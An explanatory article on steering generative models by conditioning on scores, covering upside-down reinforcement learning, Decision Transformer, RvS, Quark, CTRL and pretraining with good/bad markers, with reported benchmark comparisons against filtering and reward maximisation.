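# Upside-down reinforcement learning and user feedback as ways to steer generative models

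## What does it mean to condition a model on a score?

Score conditioning steers a generative model, an AI system that produces text, images or the movements of a robot. Developers label each training example with the score it received, train the model to produce each example when given its score, and then ask for an output with the score they want. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses the rewards from games and control tasks as scores. Related methods use star ratings, readers' written comments, or a second model's predictions of what people will like. Training is still a kind of imitation, and a bad example is as usable as a good one if it is scored correctly.

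### Models, rewards and policies

A generative model produces something by drawing it at random from a probability distribution. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of dogs. There are many possible pictures rather than a single best one, some more dog-like than others, and the model draws the likelier ones more often. Conditioning the model on a caption, such as "a dog on a snowy hill", narrows the distribution to pictures that fit the caption. The model can be conditioned on a score in the same way.

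A language model is a sequence model that generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Supervised learning trains a model on examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the model isn't given the answers. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earns more of it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns, over many trials, that heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation.

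The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over what remains of it. If the thermostat earns a point for each comfortable hour and an episode is one day, then a day with twenty comfortable hours has a return of 20. Developers usually treat a language model's whole answer as a single action and give it a single reward, so the reward and the return are the same. Rewards and returns are both scores, in the broad sense of any number or label for how good an output was.

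### Three uses for scored examples

Suppose a developer has a large stock of outputs and a score for each. The easiest approach is to train on the best and discard the rest. Lambert gives a small example of this filtering with five prompts, four answers to each, and twenty scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping the best answer to each prompt leaves five answers to train on. Keeping the five best overall gives a slightly different set because the third prompt supplies two of them (0.9 and 0.7) and the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6, supplies none. Either way, fifteen of the twenty answers go unused. Filtering also requires good outputs to select from. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as effective mainly when the model already produces high-scoring samples often.

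The second course is to train the model to maximise the score. The model generates fresh outputs, something scores them, and each update moves probability towards the higher-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works this way, with a score learned from human judgements. Left to itself the process can drift a long way from sensible text, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

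> maximise: average score − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model before steering. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) points out that an algorithm that maximises the score collects its own data, so it can find solutions that a fixed dataset doesn't contain. However, such an algorithm is also harder to run.

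The third option is conditioning, in which the developer keeps every example, writes its score beside it, and trains on all of them by ordinary supervised learning. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote the score as a number between the user's instruction and the answer in about 100,000 examples. They then asked the trained model how to improve one's time management, with target scores of 5, 0 and −5. At 5 the model gave practical advice about goals and schedules. At 0 it replied with a vague question. At −5 it produced a garbled request for some Python code to do with differential equations. The low setting produced the kind of answer that gets a terrible score, in this case a change of subject, rather than a slightly worse answer about time management.

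Hu and colleagues compared all three uses on models of the same size (8 billion parameters), with GPT-4 as the judge. Conditioning averaged 7.06 and maximising 7.02, a difference too small to mean much. Filtering averaged 6.05, below the starting model's 6.45. Human rankers also found conditioning and maximising about equal, but they ranked filtering above the starting model, which weakens the case against filtering. They judged only richness, clarity and friendliness, not whether the answers were true.

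A later comparison helps separate the effect of how a method uses scores from the effect of getting new data, which the first comparison mixed together. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using written comments as the labels. The untrained model averaged 27.0% over five benchmarks. With a fixed stock of answers, filtering reached 30.4% and conditioning 28.8%. Maximising, which generates new answers during training, reached 38.4%. Conditioning reached 38.7% when the model was also trained on new answers it had generated, each with a new comment. Most of the gain seems to have come from the new answers rather than from how the method used the feedback.

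In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give more practical reasons for conditioning on a score. Their robot model folds laundry and makes espresso. Standard maximising methods need the probability of each action, which their type of model does not readily provide. Methods that weight examples by score ignore much of the data or give it very little weight, so they amount to a kind of filtering. Amin and colleagues instead trained the model on all the data, with an extra input for whether each action was better than the robot's usual standard.

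### The formula

What a perfectly trained model should do with a requested score follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information:

> p(output | score) ∝ p(output) × p(score | output)

The left-hand side is the probability of an output given the score, and a conditioned model should sample from this distribution. The first factor on the right, p(output), is how common the output is in the training data or among the reference model's outputs. The second, p(score | output), is how likely that output is to receive the requested score. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products, which is the overall share of outputs with that score, gives the probabilities.

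For example, a collection of 1,000 stories might be 80% plain and 20% polished. If readers give five stars to 10% of the plain stories and 60% of the polished ones, the counts are as follows.

| | Stories | With five stars | Share of all five-star stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 80 | 40% |
| Polished | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100% |

A model that has learned this collection writes polished stories 20% of the time. When asked for five stars, it writes polished stories 60% of the time. The other 40% are plain because the collection has so many plain stories that even the small fraction with five stars adds up. When asked for fewer than five stars, the model would write 720 plain stories for every 80 polished ones, so only 10% would be polished.

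The other two uses of scores come out differently on the same numbers. A developer who kept only the 200 five-star stories and trained perfectly on them would also get 60%, but from a fifth of the material, and the resulting model would have no other setting. A maximiser with no penalty would write nothing but polished stories, since every plain one lowers its average, and would then look for whichever polished stories earn five stars most reliably. With the penalty it would stop somewhere between 20% and 100%, depending on β. (For some yes-or-no scores, such as whether a cat is in the picture, maximising and conditioning amount to the same thing, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes.)

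The formula also holds for other outputs and labels. For a policy, the output is an action and the score is the return that follows it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression for policies in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The trained policy is the old behaviour, reweighted by how likely each action was to lead to the requested return. Luo and colleagues replace the score with a written comment, so each response becomes more or less probable depending on how likely it is to draw that comment.

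Each training example starts with its label, and the model learns to predict the tokens that follow. With enough data, those predictions approach the left-hand side of the formula directly, so the model doesn't multiply the two factors when it runs. It could hardly do so, because, as Luo and colleagues observe, nobody can comment on an answer until it is complete, and a language model has to choose its first word long before then. The label depends on the output during training, but when the model is used, the user picks the label first.

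How closely a real model follows the formula has to be measured. On a set of mathematics problems, the model of Luo and colleagues answered 68.5% correctly when the label was a glowing comment and 17.1% when it was a scathing one, compared with 63.8% for the original model. The scathing label therefore lowered accuracy far more than the glowing one raised it. If praise always went to correct answers and the model had learned the formula exactly, conditioning on praise should produce a correct answer to every problem that the original model solves even occasionally, which is probably well over 68.5% of them.

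### Where the scores come from

Some scores are measurements. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a program's running time, which no equation gives in advance but anyone can measure by running the program. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* scored Python code by the number of style errors per character, using an automatic checker to count the errors.

Other scores come from users. Lambert lists ratings from 1 to 5, thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers, which are the most common form in practice. A choice shows only that the user preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

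A written comment can include details that a rating leaves out. Luo and colleagues imagine one answer that is correct but repetitive and another that is concise but full of typos. Both might get 0.8, and a model trained on that number could not tell the two complaints apart. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of the comment they keep, from the full text to a single number. It also warns that a model trained on the full text may learn to follow every critique, including mistaken ones.

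Most large experiments use a score model, a model trained to predict human ratings or preferences (often called a reward model). Hu and colleagues trained theirs on people's choices between answers, then used it to score all 100,000 examples, far more than they could have paid people to read. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) gave every training image seven scores from such models, for qualities such as beauty and match to the caption, and kept the scores separate so that a user could set each one.

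The source of the score matters because it determines the second factor of the formula. A program's running time varies little between runs on the same machine. Ratings from readers vary more, since one reader may give a story two stars and another may give it five. A score model gives the same story the same score every time, but that score only estimates what readers would say and can be consistently wrong.

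### Missing scores and misleading stars

The formula gives no answer when no example has the requested score. Nobody in the story collection gave six stars, so for a request of six the second factor is zero for every story. A trained network will still produce a story, because it accepts any number as input, but the examples no longer determine what kind. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a request for a five-star ghost story if the collection's only ghost story got two stars. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the requested score in the situation at hand, and the guarantees weaken as coverage shrinks. Thin coverage doesn't always ruin the result, though. Most of the training scores of Hu and colleagues lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and they still found 5.0 a better target.

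The stars may measure the wrong thing. Lambert calls human preference data a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the formula uses only the proxy. In the example, polish affects the result only through the rates at which readers give five stars. Suppose readers really reward happy endings and plain stories have more of them, so the rates are reversed, with 60% for plain stories and 10% for polished ones. Asking for five stars would then cut the polished share from 20% to 4%. Better training would not help, since a model that had learned the readers' habits more exactly would only come closer to 4%.

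## How does upside-down reinforcement learning turn rewards into commands?

A story gets one score, after it is finished, but a robot or game-playing program collects rewards as it acts. An action can affect only later rewards, so labeling it with a score requires choosing a period over which to add them up. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed using every possible period and including its length in the label. The agent (the program that acts) then takes commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action that fits the command and the current situation.

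Many conventional reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, which takes a situation and an action and predicts the return that will follow. Upside-down reinforcement learning gets its name from swapping the return and the action, so that the return is an input and the action is the output.

### Relabelling the past

The agent is trained on commands paired with actions that fulfilled them, both taken from its own history. If it collected 7 points between step 200 and step 240 of a run, its action at step 200 was a successful first move for the command "get 7 points in 40 steps", whatever it was doing at the time. A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches, since any step can be the start and any later step the end. Schmidhuber's method can train on all of them by supervised learning, even those where the agent performed poorly. "Successful" means only that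 the action worked once, so where chance affects the rewards, a poor action followed by good luck gets the same label as a good action.

Few past stretches earned exactly 7 points, and a user who wants a high return would usually be happy with more. Schmidhuber therefore adds an input that is normally 0 and is set to 1 to mean "more than". A stretch that earned 8 points can then also serve as an example of earning more than 4, more than 6 and more than 7 (half, three quarters and seven eighths of its score). In terms of Bayes' rule, the factor p(score | output) becomes the probability that an action leads to a score above the stated figure, and many more examples meet that condition. The same method works for any condition that a program can check against the record, such as ending in a particular place, or visiting it at least three times but no more than five.

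In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow commands for a return of "more than", "less than" or "exactly" a given number. One task had six levers, where the first always gave 1 point, the second 2 points, and so on. For an exact number, the agent mostly pulled the matching lever. For "less than 4" it tended to pull lever 3, though levers 1 and 2 would also have satisfied the command, and for "more than" any number it favoured lever 6. The pattern was reversed in CartPole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. There, "more than" produced returns only slightly above the stated figure, and "less than" produced returns far below it. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training examples explains both patterns. That would fit the formula, in which the command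 determines which outcomes qualify and p(output) sets their relative probabilities.

### The behaviour function

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their agent learns what they call a behaviour function:

> B = P(action | state, desired return, desired horizon)

The state is the agent's situation, and the horizon is the number of steps allowed. In a small enough world, counting gives the probability of each action, which is the share of past stretches with the given starting state, length and return that began with that action.

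Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world of four states, s0 to s3. From s0, action a1 earns 2 points and leads to s1, while a2 earns 1 point and ends the episode in s2. The only action from s1 is a3, which loses 1 point and ends the episode in s3. Episodes start in s0 or s1, so only three are possible: a1 followed by a3, a2 alone, and a3 alone. The segments of these episodes determine the whole behaviour function.

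| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

From s0, the right action for a command to earn 1 point depends on the time allowed. With one step, the agent should take a2. With two steps, it should take a1, because a1 earns 2 points and a3 then loses 1. The function has to output probabilities because several actions can fit the same command. If a2 also earned 2 points, a command to earn 2 points in one step would match one stretch beginning with a1 and one beginning with a2, so each action would get a probability of 1/2.

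A request for 3 points in one step matches nothing, so the share is zero divided by zero. In a realistic task, nearly every exact combination of state, return and horizon is missing. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the action, hoping it will fill the gaps sensibly. For example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a higher speed requires a harder hit.

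### The training loop

A network trained only on random actions has examples only of the returns those actions produce. To get beyond those returns, Srivastava and colleagues alternate between training the network and using it to act. They settled on the numbers below for LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad.

1. Record 50 episodes of random actions in a store, the replay buffer.
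2. Train the network on the buffer. Pick a random moment in a random episode, work out the return and the number of steps from there to the end, and adjust the network so that, given those two figures, the action actually taken becomes more likely.
3. Choose new commands. Take the 100 best episodes in the buffer, set the desired horizon to their average length, and draw the desired return at random between their mean return and one standard deviation above it.
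4. Run 20 new episodes under such commands, add them to the buffer, and keep only the best 600 episodes overall.
5. Return to step 2.

If the best episodes average 150 points with a standard deviation of 20, the new commands specify returns of 150 to 170. Some attempts score near the top of that range, either because the network generalised well or by chance. These episodes stay in the buffer and raise the mean, so the next commands specify higher returns. The supervised training does not favour high returns. Returns improve because the commands rise and poor episodes are discarded, so the algorithm combines conditioning with the filtering it might seem to replace. By the end, the network has not trained on low-return episodes for a long time and may no longer follow commands for low returns.

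The command also changes during an episode. If an agent is told to earn 150 points in 300 steps and earns 5 on the first step, its next command is to earn 145 points in 299 steps. This keeps the command consistent with the training labels, which always describe what remained of an episode. If the agent instead loses 5 points, the desired return rises to 155. In LunarLander, where many rewards are negative, a run of losses could raise the desired return above what is achievable, so in tests Srivastava and colleagues cap it at an estimate of the maximum possible return.

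### What the first experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agent with established methods on four tasks. They tuned every method's settings, then ran each method 20 times per task from different random starting points.

| Task | Compared with | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN, A2C | Solved the task (average return over 200); about equal to DQN, behind A2C |
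| TakeCover: dodge fireballs, using only screen images | DQN, A2C | Well ahead of both |
| Swimmer: propel a three-part robot through fluid | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum: balance a two-part pole on a cart | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Much slower; most runs reached the maximum but some failed |

The abbreviations stand for methods that predict returns, adjust the policy directly towards higher returns, or do both. None was the strongest available in 2019, and Srivastava and colleagues call them precursors of the state of the art. Upside-down reinforcement learning led on TakeCover partly because the other two methods were unstable and sometimes reached high scores but lost them by the next test. The results show that the approach works on simple tasks but has no consistent advantage over the alternatives.

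The advantage was clearer when rewards came late. In a second set of tests, the agent received the whole return only at the end of an episode. Most conventional methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. On LunarLander, only one version of A2C still did well, and only with a few of the many settings tried. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance, and on InvertedDoublePendulum it improved. A method that predicts returns usually corrects its estimate for one step using its estimate for the next, so information about a final reward travels back through the episode one step at a time. The label in upside-down reinforcement learning is the total reward up to the end of the episode, so it includes the final reward from the start.

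Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the agent follows commands or has learned only one good way to play. They gave a trained LunarLander agent a range of desired returns and averaged the return it obtained over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained return was about 0.98, even though most of the agent's later training episodes had returns close to the maximum. But an agent trained with delayed rewards scored above 200 for almost every command, and its return fell only when the desired return was very low. A third agent, which differed from the second only in its random seed, followed its commands closely. In TakeCover, where monsters appear at random, asking for a higher return mainly made the returns more variable.

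### Getting the network to use the command

The simplest design joins the command and the observation into one list of numbers and feeds it to the network. Srivastava and colleagues found this very unreliable. Early in training the episodes are all similar, so the observation predicts the action about as well without the command as with it. The network can reduce its error while giving the command almost no weight, and may then be slow to start using it.

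Their remedy was to multiply the two inputs. In the gated version, the first layer of the network computes

> g = σ(Uc + p)
> x = f(Vo + q)
> output = x × g

Here c is the command, o is the observation, and U, V, p and q are numbers the network learns. The function σ maps any value to between 0 and 1, and f is another simple non-linear function. Each feature x the network extracts from the observation passes through a gate g, whose value depends on the command. A feature that matters for a soft landing can be fully on under one command and nearly off under another. The network could still learn gates that stay constant whatever the command, but it would have to do so for every feature. In practice, results became much more consistent across runs with gating.

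### Reward-Conditioned Policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. They too found that multiplying in the command worked better than joining it to the state, on both of the simulated robots they used for that test. They also supplied a derivation that connects conditioning with maximising. Start from the aim of getting the highest average return while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the behaviour that produced the data. The best distribution over episodes is then

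> p\*(episode, return) ∝ p(episode, return) × exp(return / β)

where a smaller β gives high returns a bigger boost. The exponential depends only on the return, so the formula splits into two parts:

> p\*(episode | return) = p(episode | return)
> p\*(return) ∝ p(return) × exp(return / β)

The behaviour for any given return stays the same as in the data, and all of the improvement comes from asking for high returns more often. In theory, then, a perfectly trained conditional policy with well-chosen commands matches one that maximises reward under a KL limit, at least when the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

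Performance depended heavily on which number the policy received. Kumar and colleagues tried both the return and the advantage, which is the return minus what a value function predicts for that state. A return of 100 is poor from a position that normally leads to 120 but excellent from one that normally leads to 60, and the advantage captures this difference. The advantage version did substantially better on all four benchmark tasks. It reached 238 on LunarLander, beat TRPO overall and roughly matched or beat PPO, but remained behind the best methods of the time. The return version learned an effective policy only on LunarLander. On fixed datasets from a half-trained agent, the return version did no better than plain imitation. Using the advantage requires training a value function, which brings back the reward prediction that Schmidhuber wanted to avoid. The laundry-folding robot of Amin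 and colleagues takes a yes-or-no version of the advantage as input.

The return version's weak results may be partly due to a detail that Srivastava and colleagues criticised. Kumar and colleagues sampled a target return at the start of each episode and held it fixed, although their training labels counted only the rewards still to come. In a task that gives 1 point per step, late states would have had only small labels in training but would be paired with a large target in use.

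### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, kept the conditioning and dropped the loop. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and cannot try anything out during training. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and each episode becomes a sequence:

> return-to-go₁, state₁, action₁, return-to-go₂, state₂, action₂, …

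The return-to-go at a given step is the return from that step onwards. The network learns to predict each action from the earlier entries in the sequence, within a window that covers 30 steps for most of the Atari video games in the study. To use the model, someone supplies a target return and the opening state. The model outputs an action, the game produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. The program then adds the new target and state to the sequence, and the model outputs the next action. The command doesn't include a horizon, but the network does receive the number of the current step.

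Decision Transformer attracted attention because it competed with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading method for learning from fixed datasets. CQL learns to predict returns and keeps its predictions low for actions that are rare or absent in the data. With 1% of the available recordings of four Atari games, and on a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL on Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) and Seaquest (2.5 to 1.7), slightly lower on Pong (106.1 to 111.9), and much lower on Qbert (15.4 to 104.2). These are averages of only three runs, and the Breakout runs differed widely. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots from the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is expert level, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9.

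Conditioning again did better when rewards came late. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room, pass through an empty second room, and open a door in the third, and is rewarded only at the door. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. But plain imitation of the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time, so the benefit came from labelling episodes by their outcome, which filtering also does.

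Chen and colleagues tested whether their model, Decision Transformer, was effectively just imitating the best examples in its training data. Across eight robot datasets, imitating only the best 10% of the data gave an average score of 56.7, and Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. On Atari, where data were much scarcer, imitating the best 10% scored only 28.5 on Breakout, compared with 267.5 for Decision Transformer. Training on all the data seems to help mainly when there are too few of the best examples to learn from on their own.

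### Is the transformer necessary?

Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the robot tasks later disappeared. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original publication. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) point out that those scores come from an older version of the datasets and are no longer comparable. When they reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets, above Decision Transformer's 74.7.

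Emmons and colleagues mainly wanted to know which parts of reinforcement learning via supervised learning (RvS) matter. They used an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no gating, which receives the current state and a desired average reward but no history. It averages 71.7 on the nine datasets, while imitating the best 10% of episodes averages 74.0. The transformer's extra machinery helped very little on these tasks. On Atari, however, when Chen and colleagues cut their model's window to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that the history may help the model identify which of several players it is imitating.

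Simply joining the command to the state worked for RvS, which is surprising given the trouble Srivastava and colleagues had with it. A likely reason is that the RvS network is larger, with 1,024 units in each layer against 64 to 128 in the earlier LunarLander agent. Emmons and colleagues found that larger networks generally did better, and argue that a network needs more capacity to represent good, bad and mediocre behaviour at once. A fixed dataset of mixed quality also makes the command useful for predicting actions from the start of training. Emmons and colleagues had less success with data from random behaviour, where their method averaged 3.8 and CQL 10.1.

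The content of the command mattered more than the type of network. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. When given a desired return, the RvS network averaged 25.6 and Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. The same kind of RvS network averaged 53.5 when given the coordinates of the goal. In a simulated kitchen with several chores to complete, it scored 1.0 with a desired return and 54.0 with a goal. Emmons and colleagues suggest that information about places helps the network to generalise. Specifying a goal requires the developer to know what the reward is for, whereas a return is available for any task that has rewards.

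They also found that changing the desired return can switch the agent between two levels of performance instead of adjusting it gradually. One of their datasets mixes episodes from a mediocre walking robot with episodes from an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. No target reliably produced a return in between. The LunarLander agent with the 0.98 correlation had passed through many levels of skill during training, so it had examples for most commands. The walking data have two clusters with little between them, and the network imitated one or the other. Choosing 110 over 100 also required trial runs in the simulator, which a developer with only recordings could not do.

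### Recent work on feeding in the return

In the Decision Transformer's sequence, the return-to-go is a single number but takes up as much room as a full description of the state. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove it from the sequence. Their model, SlimDT, blends the return into the representation of the state, either before or after the transformer, so the sequence contains only states and actions and is a third shorter. A transformer's main computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so it should fall to about four ninths of the original amount, plus a little for the blending.

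SlimDT also scored higher than Decision Transformer, averaging 82.6 against 76.2 in the same table on the nine robot datasets. On six datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, a hammer and a door, SlimDT averaged 53.1 and Decision Transformer 32.2. The 53.1 is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of eight variants for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3, still a large improvement. Wang and colleagues also ran into the old problem of the weak command, since joining the bare return to the state failed. Expanding the return into 64 numbers before joining it gave an average of 45.6. A method that scales and shifts the state's features according to the return, much like the gates of 2019, worked well for walking robots but not for the hand. They attribute this to the hand's abrupt rewards, which carry information about events that the state may not show.

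Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, give the command a much larger role. Their network takes a desired return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which then plays the episode. Training compares the generated weights with those of past policies that earned that return. This could easily fail because two very different policies may earn the same return, and the average of their weights may earn a different one. Di Ventura and colleagues report that it seldom did, possibly because the generator's starting weights keep all of its policies similar in layout. They also sort the replay buffer into bands by return so that poor policies stay in the training data. In all three of their tasks, the obtained return closely followed the command over a wide range. Peak performance was less impressive. The method reached about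 300 on Swimmer, compared with 320 for an earlier method that trains a separate evaluator, and both reached 2,070 on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, treat missed targets as the main problem. They argue that the return a model achieves doesn't always match the target, and that targets are least reliable where the data has few examples or near the edge of its range. Before each action, their system, Doctor, samples several targets close to the requested one, generates a candidate action for each, and uses a value function to predict each candidate's return. It then takes the action whose predicted return is closest to the original request. If the request is for 60 and the predictions are 48, 57 and 71, it takes the action with a predicted return of 57.

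Pei and colleagues prove that the error at each decision depends on whether any candidate comes close to the requested value and on how accurate the predictions are. Adding candidates makes a close match more likely but can't correct a value function that is wrong. In tests on robot datasets with much of the high-return data removed, Doctor came closer to the requested returns than models that rely on the command alone. In a simulated clinic, raising or lowering the target made a single trained policy treat patients more or less aggressively, trading benefit from treatment against the risk of adverse events.

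## How can ratings and comments steer a language model?

Unlike games and simulated robots, text doesn't come with rewards, so a developer who wants to condition a language model has to choose a label for each passage. The label may be a star rating already in the text, a mark of good or bad, several ratings, or a written comment. A richer label lets the user ask for something more specific, but it takes more work to produce and leaves fewer training examples for any one request.

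### Ratings already in the text

An early large experiment, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), used labels that were already in the data. It trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Each passage began with a control code, a word that named its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Horror". Amazon reviews had a second code, the customer's star rating. When prompted with only the review code and a rating of 5.0, the model praised a hair product. With a rating of 1.0, it complained about a flimsy case and a screen protector that didn't fit.

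Those stars record how much a customer liked a product, and a furious one-star review may be better written than a bland five-star one. The code therefore controls the review's mood and has little to do with its quality. To get high-quality reviews, a developer would need ratings of the reviews themselves, such as other shoppers' votes on how helpful they were.

Keskar and colleagues mostly showed samples and did not measure how reliably the codes worked. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) later included CTRL in a test of tone in *Quark*. They collected openings that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, always continued negatively, and asked for positive continuations. CTRL produced them 18.9% of the time, and their own method, Quark, produced them 46.6% of the time.

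### Sorting the model's own samples

Quark starts from an ordinary pretrained model and a program that scores text. It then repeats a loop:

1. Generate continuations for a set of prompts, score them, and add them to a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by score and cut it into equal groups, or quantiles. Most of the experiments used five.
3. Put a reward token, a special symbol that stands for the group, in front of each prompt, and train the model to predict the continuation. Every group gets equal weight, and a KL penalty holds the model near the reference model.
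4. Generate new continuations with the top group's token in front of the prompt, and return to step 2.

This is close to the LunarLander loop of Srivastava and colleagues, but Quark doesn't need to calculate a new target each round. The top token always stands for the best fifth of the pool, so it always has examples, and the quality it represents rises as better samples arrive. The drawback is that the token isn't tied to a fixed score, so a user can ask for the best the model has produced but not for a score of 0.8.

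Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, a standard algorithm for maximising a score, which they also ran with a KL penalty. All the models started from the same version of GPT-2.

| Test | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Positive continuations of negative openings | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of neutral openings | 50.0% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

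Quark's text also stayed closer to normal English than PPO's. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model. In the toxicity test, Quark raised it from 11.3 to 12.5, and PPO raised it to 14.3.

The toxicity figures have a weakness, because the same Google service, the Perspective API, scored the text in both training and testing. Lu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. People judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO the figures were 12% and 12%, so Quark's small lead in the table disappeared, although people still found its text more fluent. On a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing, people judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 15% of pairs and more toxic in 8%.

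A third experiment dealt with repetition. A small GPT-2 model that always picks the most likely next token soon gets stuck in a loop, and 69% of the word pairs in its output were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40%. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens the model should avoid, reduced it to 24%, and the two together reduced it to 19%. Human ratings of overall quality rose in the same order, from 1.96 for the original model to 2.77 with Quark, 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.87 with both. When a program can locate a fault at a particular word, as it can with repetition, a single score for the whole passage discards useful information.

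Lu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. Training on the top group alone reduced the chance of a toxic continuation further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and lowered the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. The lower groups evidently helped to keep the language fluent and varied, which is an argument for conditioning over filtering. When a random token replaced the top one in step 4, the chance of toxicity was 10.9%, and when the original model supplied all the new samples, it was 18.3%. As in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, much of the benefit came from fresh samples from the improving model.

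### Good and bad marks from the start of training

By the time Quark begins, the model has already learned from the internet to write toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the labels earlier, during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored every sentence, or every line of code, and put a "good" marker in front of it if the score passed a threshold and a "bad" marker if it didn't. To generate text, they had the model continue from the "good" marker.

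Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents, perhaps because a mostly polite page can contain one insult. Leaving 1% of sentences unmarked slightly improved the model's general ability while barely worsening its behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues ran the experiment with three kinds of score. A score model estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a detector counted pieces of personal information such as email addresses, and a style checker counted formatting errors in Python code. They compared conditioning with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

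- Filtering dropped the documents with the lowest average scores and went over the rest several times, so that the total amount of training stayed the same.
- Unlikelihood training learned from the good sentences as usual and lowered the probability of the tokens in the bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression kept every sentence but gave it a weight of exp(score / β), so high-scoring sentences counted for more.
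- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting the score that the model expected at that point.

The average toxicity of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditioning. Conditioning also gave the lowest score for leaked personal information. Filtering gave the best results for Python style and performed well throughout. The two weighting methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity.

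Korbak and colleagues also compared how each method affected the model's general ability. They trained the models further on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark and averaged the results.

| Pretraining method | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
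| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

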